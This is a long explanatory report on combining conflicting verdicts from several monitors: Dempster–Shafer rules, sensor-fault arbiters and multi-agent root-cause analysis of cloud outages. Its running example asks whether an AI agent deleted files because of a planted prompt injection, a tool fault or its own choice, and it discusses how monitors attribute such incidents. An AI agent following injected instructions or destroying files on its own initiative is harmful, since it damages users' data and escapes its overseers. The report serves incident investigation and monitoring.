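The book was Glenn Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), which built on work that A. P. Dempster published in 1967. Shafer recalls that the book began as an article on weights of evidence and grew because he first had to explain belief functions. AI researchers took up the theory in the 1980s. Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, wrote that it interested them as a way to handle uncertainty in expert systems, which are programs that reason from specialists' rules.

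In Dempster–Shafer theory, a source distributes a total weight of 1, called mass, over sets of causes as well as single causes. Suppose the tool monitor's log shows that the tool did exactly what the agent asked. That is evidence against a tool fault, but it doesn't show whether the agent was following a planted instruction or acting on its own. The monitor can put a mass of 0.8 on the set {injection, own choice} and leave the other 0.2 undecided by putting it on the set of all three causes, in case the log is incomplete.

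A single label cannot express "one of these two, I can't tell which". A probability distribution also has trouble, because it must divide the 0.8 between the two causes, and an even split would imply that they are equally likely. Sentz and Ferson give the example of an expert who knows one component well, puts its chance of having caused a failure at 0.3, and knows nothing about the other two. The usual practice is to assign those two 0.35 each, even though the expert has no evidence for such precise figures.

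Two numbers then describe each set of causes A. Its belief is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside A, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅

Belief and plausibility are commonly read as lower and upper bounds on the probability. After the tool monitor's report, injection has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, so its probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A tool fault has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2.

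### Dempster's rule and the conflict measure

To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other and gives the product to whatever causes the two sets have in common. If the sets have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule adds up the conflict, discards it, and rescales the rest:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) / (1 − K), over all B and C with B ∩ C = A

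K = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), over all B and C with B ∩ C = ∅

Suppose the input monitor finds a suspicious instruction and puts 0.6 on injection and 0.4 on the set of all three causes. Combining this with the tool monitor's report gives 0.60 to injection, 0.32 to {injection, own choice} and 0.08 to the set of all three. The two reports don't conflict, so K is 0. The plausibility of a tool fault falls from 0.2 to 0.08.

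Neither monitor needed a prior, which is convenient when nobody knows how common each cause is. If incident records exist, an operator can add them as another source so that their information isn't left out. With the earlier priors of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the result is 0.61 for injection, 0.15 for a tool fault and 0.24 for own choice.

In Zadeh's example all the mass is on single causes. For the two monitors there are four products:

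- injection and tool fault: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801
- injection and own choice: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099
- own choice and tool fault: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099
- own choice and own choice: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The first three are contradictions, so K is 0.9999. Only 0.0001 is agreement, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1. The answer would still be 1 if each monitor had given the explanation they share a much smaller probability, such as one in a million. As in the logarithmic pool, the tool monitor's zero rules out injection whatever the other monitors report.

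### Is the rule at fault, or the reports?

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the reports. *Zadeh Example*, from a statistics package's documentation, credits Rolf Haenni with showing in 2005 that the surprising result came more from how Zadeh modelled the situation than from a failure of the rule. The first doctor left no mass on concussion, or on any set containing it, and so ruled it out completely. The second ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both are fully reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left, however unlikely it seemed. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) also notes that the rule assumes fully reliable experts and can mislead when they are not.

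Bayesian probability has the same problem. When all the mass is on single causes and the causes have equal priors, the Bayesian product is the same calculation as Dempster's rule. Replacing the zeros with small probabilities helps only if they aren't too small. Suppose each monitor gives the other's favoured cause one chance in 1,000, taken from its own favourite. The product then gives own choice a probability of about 0.05 and splits the rest evenly between the other two causes. If each monitor gives the other's favourite one chance in a million instead, own choice gets 0.98. The verdict therefore depends on which of these small probabilities the monitors report, and a language model is unlikely to report either accurately.

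*DSmT*, a 2006 presentation of a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original open. That objection seems weak, because the original, taken literally, has a correct answer by elimination. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* (2004) makes a better objection, that there is no theoretical way to decide beforehand whether to trust the rule's result. This matters more for AI monitors, because no operator has a monitor whose zeros are certain to be right. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calls the rule's result "dictatorial" and proposes possibility theory instead, which assesses each diagnosis from each doctor's report separately and leaves the tumour at 0.01.

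### Discounting the monitors

The usual fix, called discounting, accounts for the chance that a monitor is wrong. If the operator trusts a monitor at 0.9, discounting multiplies all its masses by 0.9 and assigns the remaining 0.1 to the set of all causes. The input monitor's report becomes 0.891 for injection, 0.009 for own choice and 0.1 undecided. The tool monitor's report changes in the same way.

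Injection now keeps some belief even though the tool monitor contradicts it, because that monitor assigns 0.1 to a set that includes injection. Before rescaling, injection and the tool fault each get 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891, own choice gets 0.0019, and 0.01 remains undecided. K is 0.81, so dividing by 1 − K = 0.19 gives about 0.47 for injection, 0.47 for a tool fault, 0.01 for own choice and 0.05 undecided.

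This answer barely depends on the trust level of 0.9. If the operator trusts both monitors equally, at any level from 0.5 to 0.99, own choice stays below 0.02. It overtakes the other two causes only when trust in both monitors exceeds about 0.9999. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right. Elimination is sound for perfect sources, but even a 1-in-1,000 chance that a report is worthless overturns the conclusion.

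Unequal trust has a much larger effect. If the operator trusts the input monitor at 0.9 and the tool monitor at 0.6, injection gets 0.77 and the tool fault 0.13. The operator's opinion of the monitors then decides the result, so the trust figures need an independent source. *Infinite classes of counter-examples* objects to discounting as an ad hoc fix applied after a bad result, and an operator who picks the figures after seeing the verdicts can indeed get almost any answer.

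*Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (Martin, 2017) describes two ways to estimate each source's reliability. One is to learn it from past cases with known answers. The other needs no answers and rates a source as less reliable the more it conflicts with the rest. An operator with few solved incidents may prefer the second, but like Dawid and Skene's method, it can favour several copies of one model over a monitor that is right.

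### Yager's rule and Murphy's averaging

Ron Yager's 1987 rule keeps the products but doesn't rescale them. It moves the conflict to the set of all causes, where it counts as ignorance. Combining the two monitors' verdicts this way gives 0.0001 to own choice and leaves 0.9999 undecided. Sentz and Ferson call this an epistemologically honest reading of the evidence, but it is nearly useless for choosing a remedy. It also gives own choice a plausibility of 1, even though both monitors reported that own choice was unlikely.

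The result of Yager's rule can also depend on the order in which the reports are combined. Suppose a third monitor repeats the input monitor's report. If the operator combines the first two reports and then adds the third, injection gets 0.99. If the operator combines the two matching reports first and adds the tool monitor's last, 0.98 is undecided and injection gets nothing of its own. To avoid this, the operator has to keep the raw products from all the reports and move the conflict only at the end, which leaves almost everything undecided.

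Murphy (2000), in *Combining belief functions when evidence conflicts*, first averages the two reports, which gives 0.495 for injection, 0.495 for a tool fault and 0.01 for own choice. She then combines the average with itself by Dempster's rule, once for two sources and twice for three, so that agreement among sources strengthens the result. Own choice drops to 0.0002, and the other two causes share the rest equally.

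This ranking is sensible, but two monitors that were each undecided between injection and a tool fault would have produced the same output as two that were each confident in a different cause. Repeating a verdict also increases its weight. Adding the third monitor from the previous example raises injection to 0.89, even if that monitor is a copy of the first and reads the same log.

*Zadeh Example* takes another approach, assuming only that at least one expert is right. Each product goes to the union of the two sets instead of their overlap, so "injection or tool fault" gets 0.98. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade had proposed this rule in the 1980s.

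| Rule | Injection | Tool fault | Own choice | Mass on two or more causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dempster, both monitors trusted at 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on all three |
| Plain average | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Murphy | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| At least one monitor is right | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.98 on "injection or tool fault", 0.02 on other pairs |

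The last row is probably the most useful to an investigator because it gives a shortlist of two without choosing between them. Sentz and Ferson recommend Dempster's rule only when the sources are reliable and the conflict is slight or irrelevant to the decision. They prefer Yager's rule as relevant conflict grows. If Yager's rule leaves mostly ignorance, they advise asking whether to combine the evidence at all.

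### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still publish new rules for combining conflicting sources. *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable Evidential Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets each source report evidence against a class as well as for it. The method then discounts each source by its reliability in training and by how much it leaves undecided. On eight standard datasets, including irises, wines and breast tumours, it averaged 87.34% accuracy, compared with 87.03% for a support vector machine, a classifier from the 1990s. With noise added, it scored 73.68%, compared with 72.64%.

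Removing the evidence against classes from the method lowered accuracy from 87.34% to 83.09%, while removing the discounting lowered it only to 87.02%. Letting sources rule answers out also reduced the conflict between them by 40% to 51% on clean data and by 60% to 74% on noisy data. This suggests that operators may gain more from asking monitors which causes they can rule out from their logs than from adjusting how much to trust each monitor.

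*Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses past cases to estimate how much to trust each source. The method groups these cases by type and gives each source a separate weight for each group, based on whether it pulled wrong decisions towards the truth or away from it. Its average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false ones, was 85.78 out of 100 across 16 datasets, and it outperformed eight other methods based on Dempster–Shafer theory. The track-record weights contributed more than any other component.

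Neither test involves a dispute about causes. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the sources are single measurements, such as petal length, and in Li and colleagues' they are decision trees. Every example also has exactly one correct class, which is always on the list. An incident may have several causes, and the list may omit some or all of them, so these scores measure only how well the methods handle weak or noisy sources.

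*Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (Usama and Jung, 2026) covers a case closer to real contradiction, since a speaker's words and tone of voice can point to different emotions. On one dataset of speech and text, the model was right 84.3% of the time, against 81.7% for the best competitor. The model was also trained to produce a conflict score, and reviewing the 20% of samples that the score flagged would have caught 80% of the errors. Each sample again has only one correct answer, but the experiment supports using conflict to decide which cases a person should examine.

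### What a high conflict value means

K alone is a poor warning that monitors disagree. Martin points out that it is usually above zero even for two identical reports. The three monitors in the original account of the deleted files all reported 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, yet K is 0.58 for any two of them and 0.81 for all three. K was also 0.81 for the two monitors in Zadeh's example once the operator trusted each at 0.9, even though they contradicted each other almost completely.

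Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013), in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm*, add that K tends towards 1 as the number of sources grows. They therefore measure how far apart the reports are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and keep the conflict only to that extent. The distance is 0 for the three matching reports and 0.99 for Zadeh's two. An investigator should treat a high K as a warning only when the reports also differ by this measure.

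If they do differ, one monitor may be unreliable. With three or more monitors, comparing them in pairs shows whether a single one disagrees with all the others. The one that disagrees isn't necessarily wrong. Lefèvre and Elouedi give the example of a target hidden behind an obstacle, which only a sensor in a different position can see. Similarly, the monitor that disagrees may have the only log that shows what happened, so the investigator should read that log before discounting the monitor.

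Conflict can also mean that the true cause isn't on the list. The theorist Philippe Smets therefore left the conflicting mass on the empty set, as possible support for a cause nobody had considered. If a backup script that no monitor watches deleted the files, each monitor might confidently choose the listed cause that best fits its own log. Rules that rescale or average the reports would spread the mass over the listed causes and remove the sign that a cause was missing.

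Finally, both monitors may be right, because an injected instruction may have done its damage through a faulty tool. The calculation so far has treated the causes as mutually exclusive. If "both" is added to the list of causes, and each monitor's 0.99 means only that its cause was involved, K falls from 0.9999 to 0.02 and "both" gets almost all the mass. The investigator still needs evidence that the two causes worked together, because adding "both" would reconcile almost any two contradictory verdicts, even two wrong ones.

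## Plant sensor alarms: fixed rules and language models as the arbiter

Averaging, multiplying and Dempster's rule apply the same formula to every monitor's numbers, whatever the causes are. An engineer who knows what each kind of fault looks like can write a more specific rule, an ordered list of tests, to serve as the arbiter that decides between conflicting verdicts. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, October 2026) sets out such a rule for industrial sensors and measures how often it names the right cause. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) then tests whether language models can do the same job.

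### What the detectors test

Suppose the readings from a tank's water-level sensor start to look abnormal. The level may really have changed (a process change), the sensor may be failing (an instrument fault), or software may have altered, repeated or lost values on their way from the sensor (data corruption). Mistaking one cause for another can send a technician to a working sensor or make operators react to a change that never happened.

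Several simple detectors check the same stream of readings. Two detect lasting shifts by adding up the gaps between each reading and its predicted value, so many small gaps in one direction raise an alarm even if no single gap would. Another compares each reading with the median of the last 11 to find outliers, which a second statistical test must confirm. A fourth measures whether the readings have become noisier than they were during calibration. The remaining detectors flag missing values, values outside the sensor's range, six identical readings in a row, and stretches that exactly repeat earlier ones.

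When the first detector fires, the rule waits 40 seconds and then works through its tests in order. The first match decides. For a single sensor, the order is:

1. Missing, out-of-range or boundary values, or a repeat of earlier readings: data corruption.
2. Readings pinned at a ceiling or stuck at one value: instrument fault.
3. Much more noise, with no change in level: instrument fault.
4. One to four confirmed outliers, with no change in level: data corruption.
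5. A change in level faster than the process could produce: instrument fault.
6. A slower change that settles at a new level: process change.
7. A slower change that is still going on: wait up to 240 seconds, then "undetermined".
8. Five or more confirmed outliers, with no change in level: data corruption.

If nothing matches, the rule dismisses the alarm. It does not count how many detectors fired. Six identical readings at the limit of the sensor's range could mean a stuck sensor or corrupted data, and the rule classifies them as corrupted data because that test comes first.

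The fifth test relies on how fast the pump can change the tank's level. In Klymenko's simulation, the limit is 0.15 units a second, where one unit is the usual size of the sensor's noise. That allows a change of 0.75 units in five seconds, and the rule adds 2.4 units as a margin for noise. A jump of more than 3.15 units, or about 1.6 cm, within five seconds must come from the sensor. Without this test, the rule's accuracy on sudden sensor offsets fell from 99.1% to zero.

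### What one sensor cannot show

A slow drift in the sensor is much harder to attribute. Each reading is the sum of the true level, the sensor's bias and some noise, so a steady rise in the bias produces the same readings as an equal rise in the water. If the tank could have filled at that rate, no test on those readings can separate the two causes better than chance. Consistent with this, of 207 drifts that the detectors flagged, the rule attributed only 2 to the instrument and 176 to the process.

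A second sensor that measures how fast the level is changing solves most of this problem, because drift in the level sensor doesn't affect it. With that sensor, Klymenko's rule attributed 198 of 213 detected drifts correctly. Across all 13 types of simulated fault, the rule's accuracy on detected events rose from 91.2% to 99.0%.

The deleted files pose the same difficulty, since the tool log can't show whether an injection or the agent's own choice caused the deletion. Rerunning the agent without the suspicious document would provide the missing evidence, like the second sensor, and closer analysis of the tool log couldn't replace that test.

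The rule did less well on real signals. When Klymenko added the same kinds of fault to recordings from a water-circulation rig, the detectors caught 80.8% of them, compared with 96.3% in the simulation, and the rule correctly attributed 84.5% of the faults they caught. Together, the detectors and the rule caught and correctly explained about 68% of the faults, down from 88%. False alarms rose from 0.22 to 3.6 an hour. Some real signals also moved faster than the declared limit, so the rule wrongly attributed 24 of 112 genuine shifts in level to the instrument.

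### Language models given the same evidence

To test language models as arbiters, Klymenko drew 260 detected incidents from the simulation, 20 for each type of fault. The rule identified the correct cause for 234 of them (90.0%). Four language models then attributed the same incidents to causes, once using the detectors' findings without the rule's decision and once using only the raw readings around the event. The prompt defined each cause but didn't explain how to rank conflicting clues.

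| Arbiter and input | Process change (of 60) | Instrument fault (of 100) | Data corruption (of 100) | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 54 | 80 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, findings | 54 | 60 | 20 | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, findings | 38 | 87 | 29 | 59.2% |
| Mistral 7B, findings | 1 | 63 | 57 | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, findings | 55 | 61 | 20 | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, readings | 0 | 98 | 0 | 37.7% |
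| Qwen2.5 7B, readings | 0 | 99 | 0 | 38.1% |
| Mistral 7B, readings | 12 | 0 | 2 | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, readings | 55 | 43 | 9 | 41.2% |

The models' errors were systematic. Given only the readings, Llama 3.2 answered "instrument" for 258 of the 260 incidents and Qwen2.5 7B for 259. Their near-perfect scores on instrument faults therefore don't show that they could recognize those faults. A program that always printed "instrument" would have identified every one and scored 38.5% overall. Mistral answered "undetermined" 190 times. When given the detectors' findings, the models had the most trouble with data corruption. Even when the findings listed five readings as missing, out of range or exactly at a limit, which points directly to corrupted data, the models more often answered "instrument".

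### Letting a model overrule the rule

A weaker arbiter could still be useful if it corrected the stronger one's mistakes. Qwen2.5 7B, the best of the four models, disagreed with the rule on 98 incidents. The model was right in 9 of these and the rule in 89. On the rule's other 17 errors, the model gave the same wrong answer. Letting the model overrule the rule would therefore reduce the number of correct attributions from 234 to 154. The other three models each corrected one of the rule's errors.

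Even the nine corrections may be luck. Twenty of the rule's 26 errors were on instrument faults, and the earlier benchmark suggests that nearly all of these were slow drifts, which look the same as a process change on a single sensor. A model that leans towards "instrument" will get some drifts right even if it interprets the evidence no better than the rule does. The disagreements also wouldn't help an operator decide which cases to send to a person. Reviewing all 98 disagreements would cover 38% of the incidents and find 35% of the rule's errors, no better than choosing incidents at random.

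This is strong evidence against using these four models as arbiters, but the models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Klymenko also designed the simulated faults around the same three causes that the rule distinguishes. A real operator would have maintenance records and readings from neighbouring sensors, which might help a model more than they would help the rule.

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. Each run was either normal or had one of five faults. A conventional classifier trained on labelled runs was right 83.3% of the time. The language models averaged 64.7% on their own and 77.4% when they also saw the classifier's diagnosis, which was still worse than the classifier alone. Choosing the right side every time the classifier and a language model disagreed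 would have given 92.8%.

Most of the loss came from models failing to adopt the classifier's correct answers. In 295 cases only the classifier was right, and the models stayed wrong in 140 of them. In 99 cases only the model was right, and it gave up its correct answer in 15. Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a correction, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 but gave up its own answer in 9 of the 12 cases where only it was right. Telling the models to weigh both sources and defer to neither lowered the average to 76.1%, as they gave up fewer correct answers but missed more corrections.

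Kim told the models that the classifier's diagnosis was not physical evidence, which may have encouraged them to discount it. Still, the problem Klymenko found persists in newer models. The survey *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026) includes a sample prompt instructing a model not to override a detector when the evidence is weak or conflicting. That seems sensible given Kim's results, although neither experiment tested that wording. Models may do better with a narrower job. In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026), a model accepted or rejected a classifier's verdicts with 91% precision. When it had to name the class itself, it was right only 7% of the time on one physically ambiguous class.

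### Six checks on a written explanation

Klymenko gives the language model a different task, which is to explain the rule's decision in two or three sentences. A program then applies six checks:

1. The reply has the required format, with a cause, an explanation and a recommended next step.
2. The cause is the one the rule decided on.
3. Every number in the explanation appears in the recorded facts, allowing for rounding. If the record has 7.43, the model may write 7.4 but not 7.5.
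4. The next step is on a list of permitted steps for that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause, as judged by a list of phrases.
6. The explanation has at most 80 words.

If a reply fails any check, the operator instead sees a standard text filled in from the record. The four models, one of which ran through two software frameworks, wrote 1,300 explanations, and 1,296 passed. The other four explanations lacked a closing bracket.

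Passing the checks is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because they compare it with the decision and not with what happened in the plant. The rule's 26 errors led to 130 explanations, and the 126 that passed all stated the rule's decision. An operator reading them would have found fluent support for an incorrect or undetermined attribution.

The checks also miss some errors of meaning. Klymenko rated a random sample of 50 accepted explanations and found 4 unfaithful to the evidence, all by Qwen2.5 7B. Three described growing noise as a bias in the sensor, and one described a sudden step as "bias or drift". Two others in the sample gave the rule's 40-second waiting period as the length of time a value had been stuck. The checks accepted them because the number 40 was in the record. A model can also pass by saying very little. Eight of the ten Llama 3.2 explanations in the sample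 only restated what the cause means. Klymenko was the only rater and had built the system, so other raters might find more or different faults.

Mechanical checks can still find errors that language models miss. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program caught all 553 faults planted in the recorded evidence for research claims, while two model-based judges with the same evidence caught 61.8% and 57.7%. The advantage is less clear in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), where a mechanical checker caught 92% of errors in molecular formulas and a model caught 71%, but only 51% of the checker's alarms were correct, compared with 86% of the model's. For incident reports, it makes sense to leave numbers, times and file names to a program and have a person check whether the explanation uses them correctly.

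### Weighing the analysers' evidence

Unlike Klymenko's design, SAGE, a system from May 2026, uses a language model as the arbiter. In *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe how four language-model analysers in SAGE examine the same series of measurements. One looks for isolated spikes, one for lasting changes, one for changes in regular cycles and one for changes in the shape of a repeating pattern. Each runs its own statistical tools on the original numbers and studies charts of the data.

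A fifth model, the Detector, receives the tool results and charts as well as the analysers' conclusions. It scores each suspected anomaly from 0 to 100 according to the size of the deviation, the statistical evidence, and how far the sources support or contradict each other, and it drops anything below 50. Because it doesn't count votes, one analyser with clear evidence of a large shift can outweigh others that found nothing. The Detector can also report an anomaly that all four analysers missed. The scores measure strength of evidence and are not calibrated probabilities.

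Most of the results concern detection. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, SAGE averaged an F1 score of 66.3 out of 100 on three collections of web and infrastructure measurements, while the best of the twelve other methods in the main comparison scored 46.1. In a separate test on 156 artificial anomalies, the analysers found 83%, and SAGE labelled the type correctly in 76% of those. For changes in pattern, the analysers found 97%, but only 31% of the labels were right. Even a correct label describes the anomaly's shape, not its cause. "Shift in the mean", for example, would fit both a real change in the tank and a sudden sensor offset.

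Kang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. On the Yahoo collection, the F1 score fell from 79.7 to 34.8 without the statistical tools and to 41.1 without specialised analysers. On the other two collections, removing the specialisation lowered the score by less than three points. The choice of language model had a large effect on all three collections. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.1 lowered the average from 66.3 to 48.2, and the small Qwen3.5-9B scored 10.6. None of these tests applied a fixed rule to the analysers' findings, so they don't show whether the language model is a better arbiter than a rule.

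### When no fixed rule fits

Klymenko's rule works because someone knew in advance what each fault looks like and how fast the tank can fill. In *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied the less orderly problem of finding the one sensor among many where a fault began. They ranked the same shortlists of up to 15 sensors with simple rules, such as which sensor deviated most or earliest, and with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from 2025. The best rule changed from system to system, and the one that did best on building equipment was never right on one of the software systems. The language model matched or beat every rule on five of six benchmarks.

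These were general-purpose rules, so the result doesn't contradict Klymenko's. It suggests that a language model is a reasonable arbiter when nobody can write down the faults' signatures. On the three industrial systems, the model's first choice was still right in only 15% to 33% of cases, partly because the true cause was missing from the shortlist about a third of the time.

A compromise is to let models investigate while fixed code controls how their findings may be used. In *Agentic4PDM* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a model diagnosing a motor or bearing must state what is still unclear and commit to a set of measurements before it sees any results, which makes it harder to stop at a convenient one. A fixed program tests each measurement tool on labelled examples to decide whether the tool's results can support a diagnosis or only suggest what to examine next. The system had the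 best overall scores among the methods Nguyen and colleagues compared, but it needs a labelled example of every possible fault.

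## Cloud service outages: combining logs, metrics and traces

A large website usually consists of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. When one fails, the services that depend on it slow down or fail too. Monitors that watch different services or kinds of data may then flag different services, though each may be detecting a real symptom of the same fault.

Engineers work from three kinds of record. A log is a list of time-stamped messages a program writes about its own activity, such as "connection refused". A metric is a number the system measures at regular intervals, such as memory use or response time. A trace follows a single request through all the services that handle it. It consists of spans, one for each operation, each with a start time, a duration and a status code. Engineers can use many traces to draw a dependency graph, in which each service is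 a point with an arrow to every service it calls.

### One fault and three suspects

Suppose an online shop has a cart service, a search service and a recommendation service, and all three call a product catalogue. The network connection to the catalogue starts to lose data, so the callers wait and try again. The log monitor finds hundreds of timeout messages from the cart service and identifies it as the cause. The metric monitor picks the search service, because waiting requests have filled its memory. The trace monitor picks the recommendation service, because it has the longest delay. The requests that do reach the catalogue take the usual few milliseconds, so the catalogue's own records look normal. A vote among the monitors ends in a three-way tie between services that did not cause the fault, and the catalogue gets no votes.

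The dependency graph shows that all three suspect services call the catalogue. Faults of this kind spread from a service to its callers, against the arrows in the graph, so a fault in the catalogue could have reached all three.

*Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from AIOps 2022, a collection of failures in an e-commerce system. For one request, the front end recorded 48,213 milliseconds for its call to the recommendation service, but that service recorded only 2 milliseconds for its own work, so the delay had to be in the network between them. A single language model with access to the logs, metrics and traces instead named the product catalogue as the cause and ranked the faulty instance of the recommendation service seventh. In effect, the model gave a service more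 weight each time it came up. The catalogue appeared eight times in the trace, on three instances, and looking it up had filled the model's context with normal readings.

The same researchers examined 100 cases that this model got wrong. In 43 of them, it had found evidence of the true cause but later dropped that cause or ranked it too low. In the other 57, it identified a symptom but didn't trace it to the cause. A single model with access to all the data may therefore not use all of it, which is one reason to divide the work among specialist agents and then combine their findings.

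### Voting on each answer

*mABC* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an early system of this kind, gave seven agents different jobs, such as collecting metrics, looking up dependencies, estimating how likely each service was to have failed and proposing a cause. All seven ran on the same language model. Whenever one agent gave an answer, any other could call a vote on it, and if the answer lost, the agent had to try again.

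An agent's voting weight is its activity score multiplied by its expertise score. The activity score rises when the agent votes or makes proposals. The expertise score rises by 0.01 each time the agent votes with the winning side and falls by 0.01 each time it doesn't. The expertise score therefore measures agreement with the majority rather than accuracy, and an agent loses influence when it alone is right. Dawid and Skene's method failed in the same way when three copies of one monitor outvoted two better ones.

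With GPT-4 Turbo, mABC scored 54.4 on faults that the researchers planted in Train-Ticket, an open-source ticket-booking system, and 45.5 on data from a 2020 contest. The score is roughly the percentage of true causes found, minus a small penalty for wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed voting to measure its contribution, the scores fell to 44.8 and 40.1. The benefit is real, but removing voting also removed the second attempt that an agent gets after losing a vote, so a simple instruction to try again might have achieved much of the gain. Dividing the work contributed more than voting did, since a single agent scored only 38.4 and 32.4.

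### A rule about which data to trust

*TrioXpert* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the vote with an arbiter. The system first trains a small model on normal periods to measure how far each metric departs from its expected value. It also filters the logs and traces and has language models summarize what remains. A Numerical Expert then gives a verdict based on the metrics and the dependency graph, and a Textual Expert gives one based on the summaries. An Incident Expert reads both verdicts with their supporting evidence and produces the joint attribution. It is prompted to prefer the Numerical Expert when the two conflict. All the experts run on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024.

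Sun and colleagues tested TrioXpert on 210 failures in a simulated shop and 133 in a bank's management system. It ranked the faulty service first in 65% and 55% of cases, respectively. On each dataset, one older method without a language model did slightly better, with 68% and 58%. TrioXpert scored highest, with 0.773 and 0.750, on a broader measure that averages how often the faulty service is ranked first, in the top two, and so on up to the top five.

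In the ablation, using the experts' outputs without coordination lowered the scores to 0.397 and 0.517. The metrics and dependency graph alone gave 0.667 and 0.625. Adding a second expert without a way to settle conflicts was therefore worse than using only one.

Identifying the type of failure depended even more on combining the data sources. In the simulated shop, the F1 score for failure type was 0.19 with only metrics and the graph, 0.26 with only logs and traces, and 0.81 with all four.

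A fixed preference for metrics still has a drawback. Sun and colleagues themselves describe an outage in which a log message, "authentication failed due to expired token", identified the cause directly, while methods based on numbers detected only a mild delay. An arbiter that always favors metrics when the sources conflict could discard that message. Letting the preference depend on the type of fault would be safer, but an operator would need solved incidents of each type to set it.

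More data doesn't always help. *MicroRCA-Agent* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to read summaries of logs, metrics and traces for a 2025 contest. Logs alone scored 23.59 points, traces 31.09 and metrics 42.78. Logs and metrics together scored 51.27, but adding traces lowered the score to 50.71. The drop is too small to show that traces hurt, but it suggests that the model gained nothing from the third source.

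### Rereading the investigation

Human engineers often start from one slow request and follow the slowest call downwards until they reach a service that is itself at fault. *Adaptive Root Cause Localization for Microservice Systems with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes RCLAgent, a system built to imitate this in three stages. It first follows the trace and forms a rough verdict. It must then look deeper, even if it already has a suspect, and check its suspicions against metrics. Finally, an agent rereads the whole investigation and settles on a cause.

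The final review is needed because the first two stages can contradict each other. In one outage, the first stage pointed to the recommendation service, while the second stage's deeper search pointed to the product catalogue. The first verdict was right, but a language model comparing the two might have chosen the second, because language models tend to favour what they read last.

RCLAgent, running on the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named the right service about 74% of the time on the AIOps 2022 dataset. The first stage alone reached 57.5%. The deeper search, which collected better evidence, added 13 percentage points, while the final review, which reconciled the verdicts, added only 3. The review added less than one point on three of the dataset's six parts and about six points on two.

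Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory Enhanced Recursive Reasoning for Root Cause Localization in Microservices*, added a memory of earlier alerts to a similar design and again reported a gain of 2.96 points from the final review. This is not a second confirmation, because their system's six scores without the memory are identical to those of the 2025 system to the second decimal place.

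| System and test | Combining step | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Train-Ticket | Weighted vote and second attempt | 54.4 | 44.8 |
| mABC, 2020 contest | Weighted vote and second attempt | 45.5 | 40.1 |
| TrioXpert, simulated shop | Arbiter that prefers metrics | 0.773 | 0.397 |
| TrioXpert, bank | Arbiter that prefers metrics | 0.750 | 0.517 |
| RCLAgent (2025), AIOps 2022 | Final review | 73.7 | 70.7 |

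The scores measure different things, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

The 2026 version of RCLAgent assigns a separate agent to every span. Each agent checks the logs and metrics for its span, reads the conclusions of the agents below it, and passes one suspect upwards with a reason and a confidence. The agent at the top writes a report. Passing up only one suspect reduces how much the agents have to read, but weak clues can be lost along the way. The system therefore also keeps each agent's findings in an evidence graph, and a final step reads the graph together with the report.

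Using the report and the graph together was better than using the report alone by an average of 5.5 points. This is the closest any of these systems comes to testing the requirement of total evidence, and the result supports it, because the findings contained information that the verdicts had lost. The report alone still scored 7.3 points higher than the graph alone.

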